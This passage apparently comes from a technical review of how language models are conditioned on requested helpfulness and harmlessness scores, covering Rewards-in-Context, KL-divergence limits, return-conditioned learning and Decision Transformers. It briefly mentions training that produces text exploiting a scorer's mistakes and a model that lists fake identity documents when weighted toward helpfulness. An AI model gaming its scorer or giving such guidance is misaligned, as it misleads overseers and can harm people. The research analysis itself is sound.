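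Larger models reached more levels and followed requests better, but even a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average when it had no examples. Choosing levels at random would give a larger error, 0.33, but always writing at a level of 0.5 would also give 0.25. The better evidence of control is that the correlation between requested and obtained levels rose with model size.

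An experiment with image generators shows even more clearly that a model can reach every level without reliably delivering the one requested. FLUX-s and SDXL produced the full range of colour saturation, yet the correlation between requested and obtained saturation was below 0.1. A level counts as reached no matter which request produced it, so a model whose outputs varied at random, regardless of the request, could reach every level. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, the tester can look up which request produced the desired level and use it again. With random sampling, the same request may produce a different level the next time.

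When asked for odd or even numbers, SmolLM3-3B was right most of the time, but it failed the controllability test, which requires success from nearly all starting prompts.

Results on one quality were a poor guide to results on another. Qwen3-4B did best on formality, but when the researchers asked for sentences with a given average word length, it reached only 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences, such as one about a cat on a mat. A good result on formality is therefore little reason to expect one on helpfulness and harmlessness.

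### What "unreachable" proves

Finding a trade-off proves that the model can reach it, at least under the conditions of the test, but a test can miss a reachable trade-off, partly because it may be rare. If none of 198 responses falls in a square, the square could still have a probability of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rarer results takes far more responses. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a tester wants to know whether prompting can bring a model's toxicity into the range from 0 to 0.4, and cares about any bin with a probability above 0.001. Their formula gives 5,073 responses for a single starting prompt, not the 2,204 that they print.

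Random sampling becomes impractical for very rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) got better estimates for small models by searching for inputs that produce the rare output and correcting for the bias this introduces. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from the inputs most likely to produce the rare behaviour.

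The tester may also have tried the wrong inputs. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find short prompts that make a model produce a chosen next word fragment. In more than 97% of cases, adding at most ten fragments was enough to produce the one that came next in the original text. In some cases, adding four or fewer made one of the least likely next fragments the most likely. Steering one fragment is much easier than steering a whole response, but the experiment shows that an output can be unlikely under ordinary prompts and still be reachable.

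There are few proven limits on which trade-offs a model can reach. Bhargava and colleagues prove one for self-attention, the part of the network that passes information between word positions, but not for a complete language model. *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes that this limit loosens as the control input gets longer. A conditioned model that can't reach a trade-off through its level tags might therefore still reach it through a page of written rules.

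The scorer can also make a target unreachable. If its harmlessness scores never exceed 0.8, no model can reach 0.9. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some text could earn formality scores close to 0 and 1. A tester can do the same by writing a response that should hit the target and scoring it.

The starting prompts matter even more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for formality. It is hard to give a very harmful answer to a request for a yogurt recipe, so a model will rarely reach the squares for low harmlessness from that prompt. If the sample contains a few such prompts, GenCtrl's final step will remove those squares, even if the model can reach them from every dangerous request. The tester should therefore run the method separately on benign, borderline and harmful prompts, with enough prompts in each group to satisfy the second bound. With the settings in the example, this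 requires 57 prompts per group and 33,858 responses in total.

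## Why some trade-offs are out of reach

Tests can show that a model rarely or never delivers a trade-off such as (0.8, 0.9), but not why. Much of the reason is that training on scored responses has limits that would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

### Conditioning as a filter

Under ideal conditions, the basic recipe of writing scores into the prompt teaches the model P(y | x, g), the probability of response y given the prompt x and the scores g. Bayes' rule splits this into three parts:

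P(y | x, g) = P(y | x) × P(g | x, y) / P(g | x).

Here P(y | x) is the response's frequency in the training data, P(g | x, y) is the chance that it receives the scores g, and P(g | x) is the share of all responses to the prompt that receive them. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that this kind of training reweights the behaviour in the data. A response that never appears in the data therefore still has a probability of zero after reweighting.

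If the scorer always gives the same text the same scores, P(g | x, y) is either 1 or 0. Conditioning then removes every response with scores other than those requested and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor.

Suppose the data contain 100 responses to a prompt, of which 60 score (0.9, 0.3), 39 score (0.3, 0.9) and one scores (0.8, 0.9). A request for (0.8, 0.9) always produces that one response, although it makes up only 1% of the data. For a request for (0.9, 0.9), the formula gives 0/0, because no response has those scores.

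A real network asked for (0.9, 0.9) will still write something, and it may generalise sensibly from similar requests. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on unseen combinations of attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense. CTRL, an older model that takes attributes as tags, averaged 78.89% accuracy on familiar combinations and 75.09% on an unseen one when only one was left out of training. When the training data covered every attribute but as few combinations as possible, accuracy was 77.87% on familiar combinations and 65.94% on unseen ones. In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022), a model that took its instructions in ordinary language had little trouble with new combinations.

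So a model can sometimes produce a missing combination. But a sentence can easily be both negative and in the past tense, so these results are much weaker evidence about qualities that conflict.

### How far the model has to move

The filter also determines how different the conditioned model must be from the base model. Suppose the base model wrote the training data, and its responses meet a request with probability p. The filter multiplies the probability of each of these responses by 1/p. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and since the ratio is the same for every response that remains,

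KL(filtered model, base model) = log(1/p).

Always meeting a request that the base model meets half the time requires a divergence of 0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the base model. This rises to 2.3 nats for a request that the base model meets 10% of the time and 4.6 nats for one it meets 1% of the time. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that no model that always meets the request can be closer to the base model than the filtered one.

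Meeting the request only some of the time requires less movement. For a success rate of μ, the minimum is

KL = μ log(μ / p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ) / (1 − p)).

If p is 1%, a success rate of 50% requires 1.6 nats and a rate of 90% requires 3.8.

The same filter appears in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a response that meets the request and 0 for any other. The best policy then multiplies the base probability of each suitable response by exp(1/β) and rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the updated model is optimal by showing that the penalised reward equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the updated one,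 so it is highest when the two are identical. As β approaches zero, the updated model approaches the filtered model.

At ordinary values of β, the trained model does not always meet the request, and how often it does depends on the base model. If the base model meets the request half the time, training with β at 0.455 raises this to about 90%. If the base model meets it 1% of the time, the same β raises this to only about 8%, and reaching 90% would take a β of about 0.15. A developer who uses the same β for every target may therefore conclude that targets the base model rarely meets are impossible.

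Limiting how far training can move a model also limits how much its average scores can rise. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the gain in average reward is at most on the order of the square root of the KL divergence. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality caps the gain at √(KL/2). If training moves a model by only 0.02 nats, its average helpfulness can't rise by more than 0.1.

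Best-of-N sampling has a built-in limit. If the probability p that a draw is suitable is 1%, then 100 draws include at least one suitable response 63% of the time. Keeping a suitable response whenever there is one moves the distribution by 2.3 nats.

Weakening the penalty carries a risk because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't learn the general rule. With β at 0.1, it wrote the same valid sequence 97% of the time. Dymetman expects something similar in language models but doesn't prove it. A conditioned model might therefore reach the target scores by repeating a few stock responses.

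### When training on scored examples works

The idea of conditioning on a score comes partly from robot control and games. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) observed in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that a mediocre attempt at a task is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result. An agent can therefore learn from all its attempts, as long as each is labelled with its *return*, the total reward it earned.

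Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way will come close to the requested return under three conditions:

1. **Coverage.** From every starting point, the target return appears in the data with a probability of at least α.
2. **Near determinism.** The same action in the same situation has the same result, except with a probability of at most ε.
3. **Consistency.** Whenever the agent earns some reward, the remaining target falls by the same amount.

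If H is the number of steps, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

When a fixed scorer rates a single reply from a language model at the end, the third condition holds automatically and ε is zero. The shortfall is therefore zero for any target that the data cover at all.

But this result assumes unlimited data. With N examples, the bound on the additional error is proportional to 1/α and shrinks only with the fourth root of N. Keeping the bound constant for a target that is ten times rarer takes 10,000 times as much data. The bound is for the worst case, and a network that generalises well from low scores to high ones may need far less data.

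A navigation experiment shows that the method can fail when high-return examples are rare, even in a deterministic environment. The agent earned 1 point per step in a goal area and lost 1 point per step in a ring surrounding it. The training data came from random walks, and those that reached the goal had usually lost more points in the ring than they gained. Agents trained on these walks never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the researchers removed the ring and made the reward rise gradually towards the goal. Rewards-in-Context may have a similar difficulty near the Pareto front, where its training data are sparse.

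### Conditioning on success

A developer can also replace exact scores with a pass mark, such as at least 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and train the model only on responses that pass. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that the model's success rate can't fall if it learns the successful behaviour exactly.

The proof also shows that when success conditioning fails, it does so by hardly changing the model. The expected relative improvement from a choice equals a measure of how much the policy changes there, and both equal a measure of how strongly the choice affects success. In Russo's example, an agent picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After training on its successes, it picks the better option 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

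With a fixed scorer, the response alone determines success, so exact conditioning would raise a pass rate of 1% to 100%. Real training only approximates this conditioning. For text, Russo shows that the success rate is off by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess prediction error over a whole response. An error of 0.02 nats could lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, which is uninformative, and a response of 200 word fragments reaches that level with an error of just 0.01 nats per fragment.

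The guarantee also applies only to success as the developer defined it. If the pass mark covers helpfulness alone, harmlessness can still fall.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that aims at every step for the best return that the data contain from its current situation, instead of following one target from start to finish. This lets it join the good beginning of one attempt to the good ending of another, which researchers call *stitching*. They prove that the ideal version of this method does at least as well as the usual method with any consistent target.

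The new method also needs no target, which avoids the risk of setting one too high and lowering the score. In one simulated running task, the usual method scored 43.1 when the target was 70% of the way from a random agent's return to an expert's, but 25.5 when it was 110% of the way. The new method scored about 42. In another task, though, the higher target raised the usual method's score from 65.0 to 106.5.

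Stitching together parts of different recorded responses probably does little for a single reply. A language model's situation is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, so two responses to the same prompt share a situation only until their first differing word. After that, the best recorded ending already belongs to a complete response in the data, so conditioning can't produce a better response than the best one recorded unless the network generalises.

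### Luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) raise a more basic objection in *You Can't Count on Luck*. If a high return was due to luck, imitating the actions that preceded it won't reliably produce the same return.

Paster and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and two gambles, one of which sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe option and one third took this gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns −0.17 on average. More data won't help, because selecting only the attempts that earned 1 removes every attempt in which the gamble lost. They prove that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve only outcomes that don't depend on randomness outside its control.

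The objection fails when a language model writes one reply and a fixed scorer rates it. The model samples its words at random, but it sets the probabilities, and conditioning changes them. The finished text then determines the scores. Chance can still affect the scores in two ways.

One reason is that ratings are noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two large projects in which human annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. Suppose the data contains equal numbers of two kinds of response, one that raters call harmless 90% of the time and one that they call harmless 30% of the time. Then 75% of the responses labelled harmless are of the first kind. A model that learns from these labels will produce the same mixture when asked for harmless responses, and raters will call 75% of its responses harmless. This is better than the 60% in the original data, but a user who asked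 for harmless responses might have expected 100%.

Using a reward model's scores as labels largely avoids this problem, since a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. Paster and colleagues also reduce the effect of luck on the labels, by grouping attempts so that the groups carry no information about luck and labeling each attempt with its group's average return. In Connect Four, this raised the best performance from 0.80 to 0.99 of the maximum. A reward model can still be consistently wrong, but luck doesn't cause those errors.

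Trade-offs can also be out of reach in conversation, which Paster and colleagues list among tasks with an element of chance. If someone asks how to open a lock, the model can answer at once or first ask whose lock it is. Answering at once scores well on both qualities if the user turns out to be locked out of their own home, and badly if they turn out to be a burglar. Conversations with high final scores therefore include many immediate answers to people locked out of their homes and few to burglars. A model conditioned on high scores may learn to answer at once, as if the user were certain to be honest. The theory's favourable result for single replies doesn't carry over to scores for whole conversations.

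### Requests that contradict themselves

Suppose no response in the training data scores 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but some score 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, and others score the reverse. If the request is for 0.9 on both, either kind of response would miss by 0.2 on one quality. Neither the request nor the training data determines which quality to sacrifice.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) faced this problem with robots in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A Decision Transformer is a network that predicts an agent's next action from its recent history and the total reward it is still supposed to earn. The constrained version also receives a limit on further cost, a count of safety violations such as leaving a permitted area or going too fast. A user might request a total reward of 80 with a cost of at most 10.

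A pair of targets is infeasible if the reward is higher than any recorded attempt achieved at that cost. To make the robot give priority to safety in such cases, the researchers added examples to the training data:

1. Pick a cost limit at random from the range in the data.
2. Pick a target reward that is too high for that cost.
3. Among the recorded attempts that stay within the cost limit, find the one with the highest reward.
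4. Add a copy of this attempt to the data, labelled with the infeasible pair.

The network thus learns to answer an impossible request with the best safe attempt. The equivalent for a language model would be to label the most helpful response that scores at least 0.9 on harmlessness as (0.9, 0.9), even if its helpfulness is only 0.7.

The researchers tested the method on five tasks with simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. They scaled the cost so that the limit was 1.

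| Training | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.99 | 0.72 |
| Without the relabelled examples | 84.97 | 1.54 |
| Ordinary Decision Transformer with a cost input | 86.37 | 4.42 |

The robot exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks without relabelling, but stayed within it on all five with relabelling and earned only about 2% less reward. When the researchers kept the limit fixed and requested higher and higher rewards, the version without relabelling eventually exceeded the limit, while the full method did not.

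With the remedy, a user who requests the infeasible pair (0.9, 0.9) will still get (0.7, 0.9), but can know in advance that helpfulness will fall short. The remedy also deliberately makes some labels false, so a tester shouldn't expect requested and achieved scores to match in the infeasible region.

Errors in the scores can also mislead the search. Step 3 looks for the attempt with the best scores, which may be due to luck, so the researchers removed outliers and sampled from several attempts near the best one. A language model's developer would need similar precautions, because the most helpful response that passes a harmlessness minimum is unusually likely to be one whose harm the scorer missed.

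### Which limits further training can remove

A trade-off can be out of reach for at least four reasons, and more training doesn't help with all of them.

| Cause | Situation | Can further training remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The base model can't write a suitable response in any practical number of attempts | Yes, but it usually needs new material, such as examples from people or a stronger model |
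| Missing data | The base model can write one, but the training data contain too few | Yes, with more scored responses |
| Limit on movement | Suitable responses exist, but training keeps the model too close to the base model | Yes, with a looser limit |
| Mutually exclusive aims | No response to the prompt can score well on both qualities | No |

Whether a response counts as missing ability or missing data depends on the sampling budget. If a model produces a response with a probability of one in a million, a developer who can draw only 1,000 responses will probably never see it, so the model effectively lacks the ability. If the developer can draw ten million, the response is only missing from the data. Even after the developer adds it, the KL penalty may still prevent the model from learning to give it, because conditioning on that response would require a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from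 the original model.

Kumar and colleagues collect missing data in rounds. In each round, their agent attempts the task with a target return near the highest it has achieved so far. They label the attempt with the return it earned, add it to the data, retrain the agent and raise the target. In their tests, the method worked but performed much worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

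Selecting and training in rounds can greatly reduce the sampling needed. Getting 1,000 responses from the best 0.1% of what the base model writes by sampling directly takes about a million attempts. If a developer instead draws 10,000 responses, trains on the best tenth, and repeats this twice, 30,000 attempts are enough, assuming a perfect fit each time. The model still moves 6.9 nats from the base model, in three steps of 2.3. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the target. If every response is either a refusal or full compliance, the best tenth of one round may be no closer to the target than the rest.

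A developer who sets the KL penalty's weight, β, to zero but stops training early may still limit how far the model moves from its starting point, much as the penalty would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Loosening this limit makes rare trade-offs easier to reach, but risks stock responses and text that exploits the scorer's mistakes.

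Training can't deliver a requested pair of scores if the scoring rules make that pair impossible. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a rubric that rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately, each from 1 to 10. A response that refuses, withholds information or redirects the user gets at most 2 for helpfulness, and one that mostly refuses but gives a partial answer gets at most 4. Usable harmful guidance gets a low score for harmlessness, however accurate it is. No response to a request for help sabotaging someone's brakes can therefore score 9 on both.

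Such prompts also limit average helpfulness. If they make up 20% of a test and the model refuses them all, its average can't exceed 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, even if every other answer is perfect. A user who wants 9 would have to accept harmful answers, set separate targets for harmful and benign prompts, or choose a rubric that gives credit for suggesting a safer alternative.

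## How a requested number is turned into behaviour

Even when a model can produce a particular trade-off, it may not do so on request. A formula has to turn the user's preference into numbers for the prompt, and the network then has to produce responses that match those numbers. Rewards-in-Context, the 2024 method that writes the wanted scores into the prompt, illustrates both steps, and later papers have criticised each.

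### How Rewards-in-Context trains a model

Yang and colleagues applied the basic recipe to Llama-2 7B and the crowdworker data from Bai and colleagues, which contain about 160,000 prompts with responses. They rescaled the reward models' scores for each quality to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and rounded them to one decimal place. A score of 1.0 in the prompt therefore means one standard deviation better than the average response in the data.

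Most responses in the data are close to average on both qualities, and few lie near the Pareto front. To get more of these, the researchers added an online stage, in which the model generates its own training data:

1. Pick 20,000 training prompts at random. For each one, request the maximum for one quality and a random score for the other.
2. Have the model respond, and score the responses with the reward models.
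3. Discard every response that is at or below the 70th percentile on both qualities.
4. Label the remaining responses with the scores they earned, not the scores requested, and fine-tune the model on them and some of the original data.

The filter in step 3 favours lopsided responses. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 70th percentile is at about 0.52, so the filter discards a response that scores (0.5, 0.5) but keeps one that scores (0.6, −2.0). Online fine-tuning improved the front noticeably without the filter, and adding the filter improved it only slightly more. With two online rounds, training took 153.2 GPU hours, about a tenth of what five separately trained models needed.

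The finished model's answers change with the requested weights. One user wanted to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed the fake documents to obtain. With equal weights, it described an ordinary job application, including the proof of identity to bring. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it didn't understand the question, which the researchers say it often does at that setting.

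### From weights to requested scores

Users of Rewards-in-Context don't choose the scores themselves. They give weights that add up to 1, and a formula converts each weight w into a requested score. For two qualities, the formula in the main experiments is:

- If w is at least 0.5, request the maximum score.
- If w is below 0.5, request 2w × (maximum − minimum) + minimum.

Suppose both scores run from −3 to 3, and a user puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. The requested scores are then 3.0 for helpfulness and 2 × 0.3 × 6 − 3 = 0.6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, both requested scores are 3.0. A user who asks for a compromise therefore makes the most demanding request possible, in the region where the training data are scarcest.

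The formula comes from an optimisation problem. Yang and colleagues rescale the obtained scores to run from 0 to 1, call them z₁ and z₂, and look for the requests that maximise w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. To represent the conflict between the qualities, they require that

z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ ≤ 1,

where p sets how severe the conflict is. With p = 2, the best available results form a quarter circle, and the balanced one is about (0.71, 0.71). As p approaches infinity, the quarter circle becomes a square, and the model can get (1, 1). The qualities then don't conflict at all.

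The main experiments use p = ∞. Solved exactly, this version requests the maximum for both qualities whatever the weights are, so the user would have no control. The researchers therefore added the rule that lowers the request for any quality with less than half the weight. They also tried p = 2 and a simple linear formula, w × (maximum − minimum) + minimum. On the scale from −3 to 3, the three versions request very different scores:

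| Weights | Linear | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 3.0 and −3.0 | 3.0 and −3.0 | 3.0 and −3.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.2 and −1.2 | 2.5 and −0.6 | 3.0 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 3.0 and 3.0 |

The linear formula gave a worse front than the other two, probably because its requested scores for helpfulness and harmlessness always add up to zero here, so they are never both above average. With equal weights, both are exactly average.

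### When the results level off

Turning the solution into requests requires knowing which score the model delivers for each request. Yang and colleagues assume a linear relationship, in which the lowest request gives the lowest score, the highest gives the highest, and equal steps in between have equal effects. They also assume that each score depends only on the request for that quality, although a request for more helpfulness may well reduce harmlessness.

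If the results level off, the formula makes much of the user's control ineffective. Suppose a model delivers exactly what the user requests up to a score of 1, and never more than 1. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become requests of 3.0 and 1.8, which both produce a score of 1. Any helpfulness weight between one third and two thirds, a third of the control's range, gives the same result, (1, 1).

The paper's plots suggest that something like this happens. In tests of one quality at a time, obtained scores rose from roughly −3 to 2 as requested scores rose from about −4 to 2 or 3. When helpfulness and harmlessness were requested together, obtained scores changed much less with the request. Requests ran from about −4 to 4, but average harmlessness stayed roughly between 0 and 1.2, and average helpfulness didn't go much above 1.5. The formula requests about 4 for at least one quality at every setting,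 so the model always missed at least one requested score by 2.5 or more.

A score of 4 was not a realistic target. The researchers set the limits of ±4 using random draws from a normal distribution, so that extreme scores in the data would not distort the requests. In such a distribution, about one response in 32,000 would score above 4, and the plot of the real training data ends below 4 on both axes.

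The two better formulas also gave very similar fronts. With equal weights and limits of ±4, one formula sets both requested scores to about 1.7 and the other sets them to 4. A model that delivered the requested scores would have produced a far better front with the second formula, so the similarity is good evidence that raising the requested scores beyond some point has little effect.

In robot control, where much of this approach comes from, users also routinely request rewards that they don't expect the model to reach. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) explains that users of a Decision Transformer, a network that takes a target reward as input, generally set the target above the theoretical maximum to push the agent towards higher rewards. This works for users who only want the best performance, but a user who wants 0.7 rather than 0.9 needs intermediate targets to produce matching results.

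The formula also can't make a model use both numbers. When Yang and colleagues requested two qualities that tend to rise together, such as a summary's length and reading difficulty, they found no clear front. They think the model mostly followed one score and ignored the other.

### Can the formula express every trade-off?

With M qualities, the formula sets the request for a quality to its maximum once that quality's weight reaches 1/M. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *ParetoHqD* that every weight above this threshold leads to the same request, so the formula can't capture the different trade-offs that users want.

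With two qualities, one requested score is always the maximum, but the other changes with the weights, so different weights still produce different prompts. Users can't request a moderate score for both qualities, such as (1.2, 1.2).

The objection is much stronger for three qualities. On the scale from −3 to 3, the weights (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) both become requests of (3.0, 3.0, 0.6). The model receives identical prompts from users with these two sets of weights, so training cannot make it treat them differently.

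Gu and colleagues propose interpreting the weights as a direction. They draw a line from the ideal point, which has the maximum score for every quality, through the point that the linear formula would request. For weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the line runs from (3, 3) through (1.2, −1.2). Points on this line fall short of the ideal by 3 parts on helpfulness for every 7 parts on harmlessness, so the shortfall is smaller for the more important quality. They then fine-tune a model on the 100 high-scoring responses closest to the line, followed by 50 more from the models' own output.

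ParetoHqD, the method of Gu and colleagues, had a hypervolume of 0.7526 on helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.6325 for Rewards-in-Context. On a summarisation task, they found that the results of Rewards-in-Context were poorly spread along the front, which they attribute to the formula. But the two methods differ in much more than the formula. ParetoHqD trains a separate model for each of eleven preferences, on a small selection of good responses, and doesn't write any scores into the prompt. None of the experiments changes only the formula, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from it. Yang and colleagues did change only the formula in their comparison, and the version that Gu and colleagues criticise beat the linear one.

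Gu and colleagues also found that 41.88% of the responses from Rewards-in-Context had collapsed, compared with 7.03% for ParetoHqD. They counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a short phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. They blame the collapse on weighted sums, which can select training responses that reflect conflicting preferences.

The paper's own ablation suggests another cause. After ordinary fine-tuning on responses with high weighted sums, 35.74% of the model's responses were collapsed. Using weighted sums to select only a small set of the best responses cut this to 6.74%, and selecting by direction instead cut it to 6.11%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from using fewer and better examples, not from abandoning weighted sums.

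The direction helped with variety. Gu and colleagues built a dataset whose front had a dent, and found that using directions selected training examples from the dent while using weighted sums selected none. This is good evidence against selecting data by weighted sums, but Rewards-in-Context doesn't have that problem because it trains on responses with all kinds of scores.

### Do language models understand the numbers?

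The weakness may be in the network rather than the formula. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai et al., 2025) argues that Rewards-in-Context relies on numerical reasoning, which language models are bad at. To follow a request for 0.9, a model has to learn that 0.9 is closer to 0.8 than to 0.3.

One method replaces the scores with a label. It trains ten *utility functions*, each of which combines several scores into one value in a different way. For each response in the training data, it finds the function on which that response ranks highest compared with other responses, and writes the function's index into the prompt. A user's weights later select one of the ten functions. The index serves only as a name, so the model doesn't need to learn that 8 is close to 9.

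The claim that models handle numbers badly comes from other research, and the paper doesn't test it directly. It offers three kinds of evidence for the new method:

- **Better fronts.** The fronts generally lie outside those of Rewards-in-Context. But the methods also differ in how many examples they have for each request. Scores from −4.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1 allow 6,561 pairs, so 160,000 responses provide an average of 24 examples per pair, and far fewer near the front. Ten labels would have an average of 16,000 each. The labels might work better for this reason alone, even if the model understood numbers perfectly.
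- **A user study.** Twelve people compared responses to five prompts, and preferred the new method in 46 of 60 votes. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001, but this treats the votes as independent, when twelve people were judging the same five pairs. Even if the new method had won all five pairs, a test that counted pairs would give a p-value of about 0.06. The study also covered humour and helpfulness, not harmlessness, and some prompts asked for humour in words.
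- **A check that the model follows the label.** When the prompt requested the ninth function, the responses had an average value of 0.68 on that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 on the others. This is what a working label would produce. But the check covers only one of the ten labels, and the responses might have scored well on the ninth function whichever label the prompt contained.

One could test the claim about numbers by training two models on the same data, with the same ten groups of responses, and naming the groups by their average scores for one model and by arbitrary symbols for the other. If the symbols worked better, poor understanding of numbers would be a convincing explanation. Without such a test, that explanation is plausible but unproven. Like level tags, the labels give a tester no score to compare with the result.

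### Level tags have the same problem

Level tags are also labels, and the responses to them can be just as compressed. In *MOSLIM*, Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) trained a model to follow tags that request a level from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and honesty, and one of two levels for harmlessness. They used reinforcement learning with a reward model that sorts responses into these levels. The reward increases with the reward model's confidence that a response belongs to the requested level. Their training therefore checks new responses against the request, which Rewards-in-Context doesn't do.

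The results rose with the tags, but not by much:

| Quality | Result at the lowest tag | Result at the highest tag |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Honesty | 2.51 | 3.79 |
| Harmlessness | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The results come from public benchmarks, whose scales may not match the scale of the tags. If they do, helpfulness rose by 1.3 points when the requested level rose by 4. A user who asked for the lowest level got 1.5 points more than requested, and one who asked for the highest got 1.2 points less. It is safer to conclude that the tags shift behaviour in the requested direction and that the harmlessness tag has very little effect.

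Zhang, Jiang and Yang also tested joint requests, which Guo and colleagues had left out of their averages. With the highest tags for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the model scored 3.77 for helpfulness and 0.87 for harmlessness. Helpfulness was almost the same as when the prompt requested only helpfulness, but harmlessness was higher than the 0.77 the model scored when the prompt requested only harmlessness. Adding a request for helpfulness thus seems to have raised harmlessness by 0.10, twice as much as changing the harmlessness tag did. This difference may be noise, but if so, the smaller effect of the harmlessness tag may be too.

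The reward model may be partly responsible for the weak control. On the scale used for this test, which was the finest, reward models identified the exact level of a response only 29% to 38% of the time, depending on their size. Their accuracy was 66% to 72% when helpfulness and honesty had two levels each. Training can hardly teach the language model to distinguish a 4 from a 5 if the reward model can't. The researchers didn't repeat the tag test with a more accurate reward model, so this explanation is also unconfirmed.

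### Evidence from robots and games

The clearest evidence that models underuse the requested number comes from control tasks. A Decision Transformer's *return-to-go* is the reward it still has to earn. This number ends at zero if the agent hits its target exactly.

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tracked a simulated four-legged robot's return-to-go, which is the target total reward minus the reward earned so far. For every target they tried, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero. The agent kept earning rewards at the same rate after reaching its target, as if it had no target.

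They suspected the network's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. These weights add up to 1, so giving more to one part leaves less for the others. In the first layer, the network gave most of the weight to the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and very little to the return-to-go.

Low attention alone doesn't prove that a network ignores the request. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) shows that under standard assumptions only the latest return-to-go matters. The earlier ones add only the rewards already received, which don't help the agent choose its next action. A good network could therefore give most returns-to-go no attention, so the robot's behaviour is stronger evidence of whether the network uses the request than the attention weights are.

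Tanaka and colleagues changed the network so that it couldn't avoid using the request. One new component attends only to the return-to-go, and another uses it to rescale the information about states and actions. They then requested seven evenly spaced targets, scaled so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 100. On one of the datasets for the four-legged robot, the average error fell from 23.2 to 3.5.

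How well this worked depended heavily on the training data. The table gives the average error over four simulated robots.

| Training data | Decision Transformer | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts from an agent's whole training up to medium skill | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Attempts by a medium and an expert agent | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Attempts by a medium agent only | 28.5 | 20.0 |

An agent that ignored the request and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6. The ordinary Decision Transformer did no better than this when trained only on data from a medium agent. The scale somewhat exaggerates the differences between datasets, because 100 points cover a smaller range of rewards when the attempts are similar.

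Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found the same problem in newer methods. In one running task, several models barely reacted to the requested reward. Their method adds a second network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. During training, they raise or lower the request slightly and penalise the model if the estimated reward moves in the opposite direction. The penalty enforces only the direction of the change, but it also brought the results much closer to the targets. Over nine datasets, the typical error was 9 points, compared with about 21 for a Decision Transformer and 18 for the network from Tanaka and colleagues.

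The two earlier methods with the highest total performance had the largest errors, about 33 and 34 points. Always scoring 50 would have given an error of about 29 points. These methods push the agent towards the most valuable action whatever the user requests. A developer who compares conditioned models only by their best scores could therefore choose the ones that follow requests least closely. High performance is still compatible with following requests, since the method from Yang and Zhang had the highest total performance.

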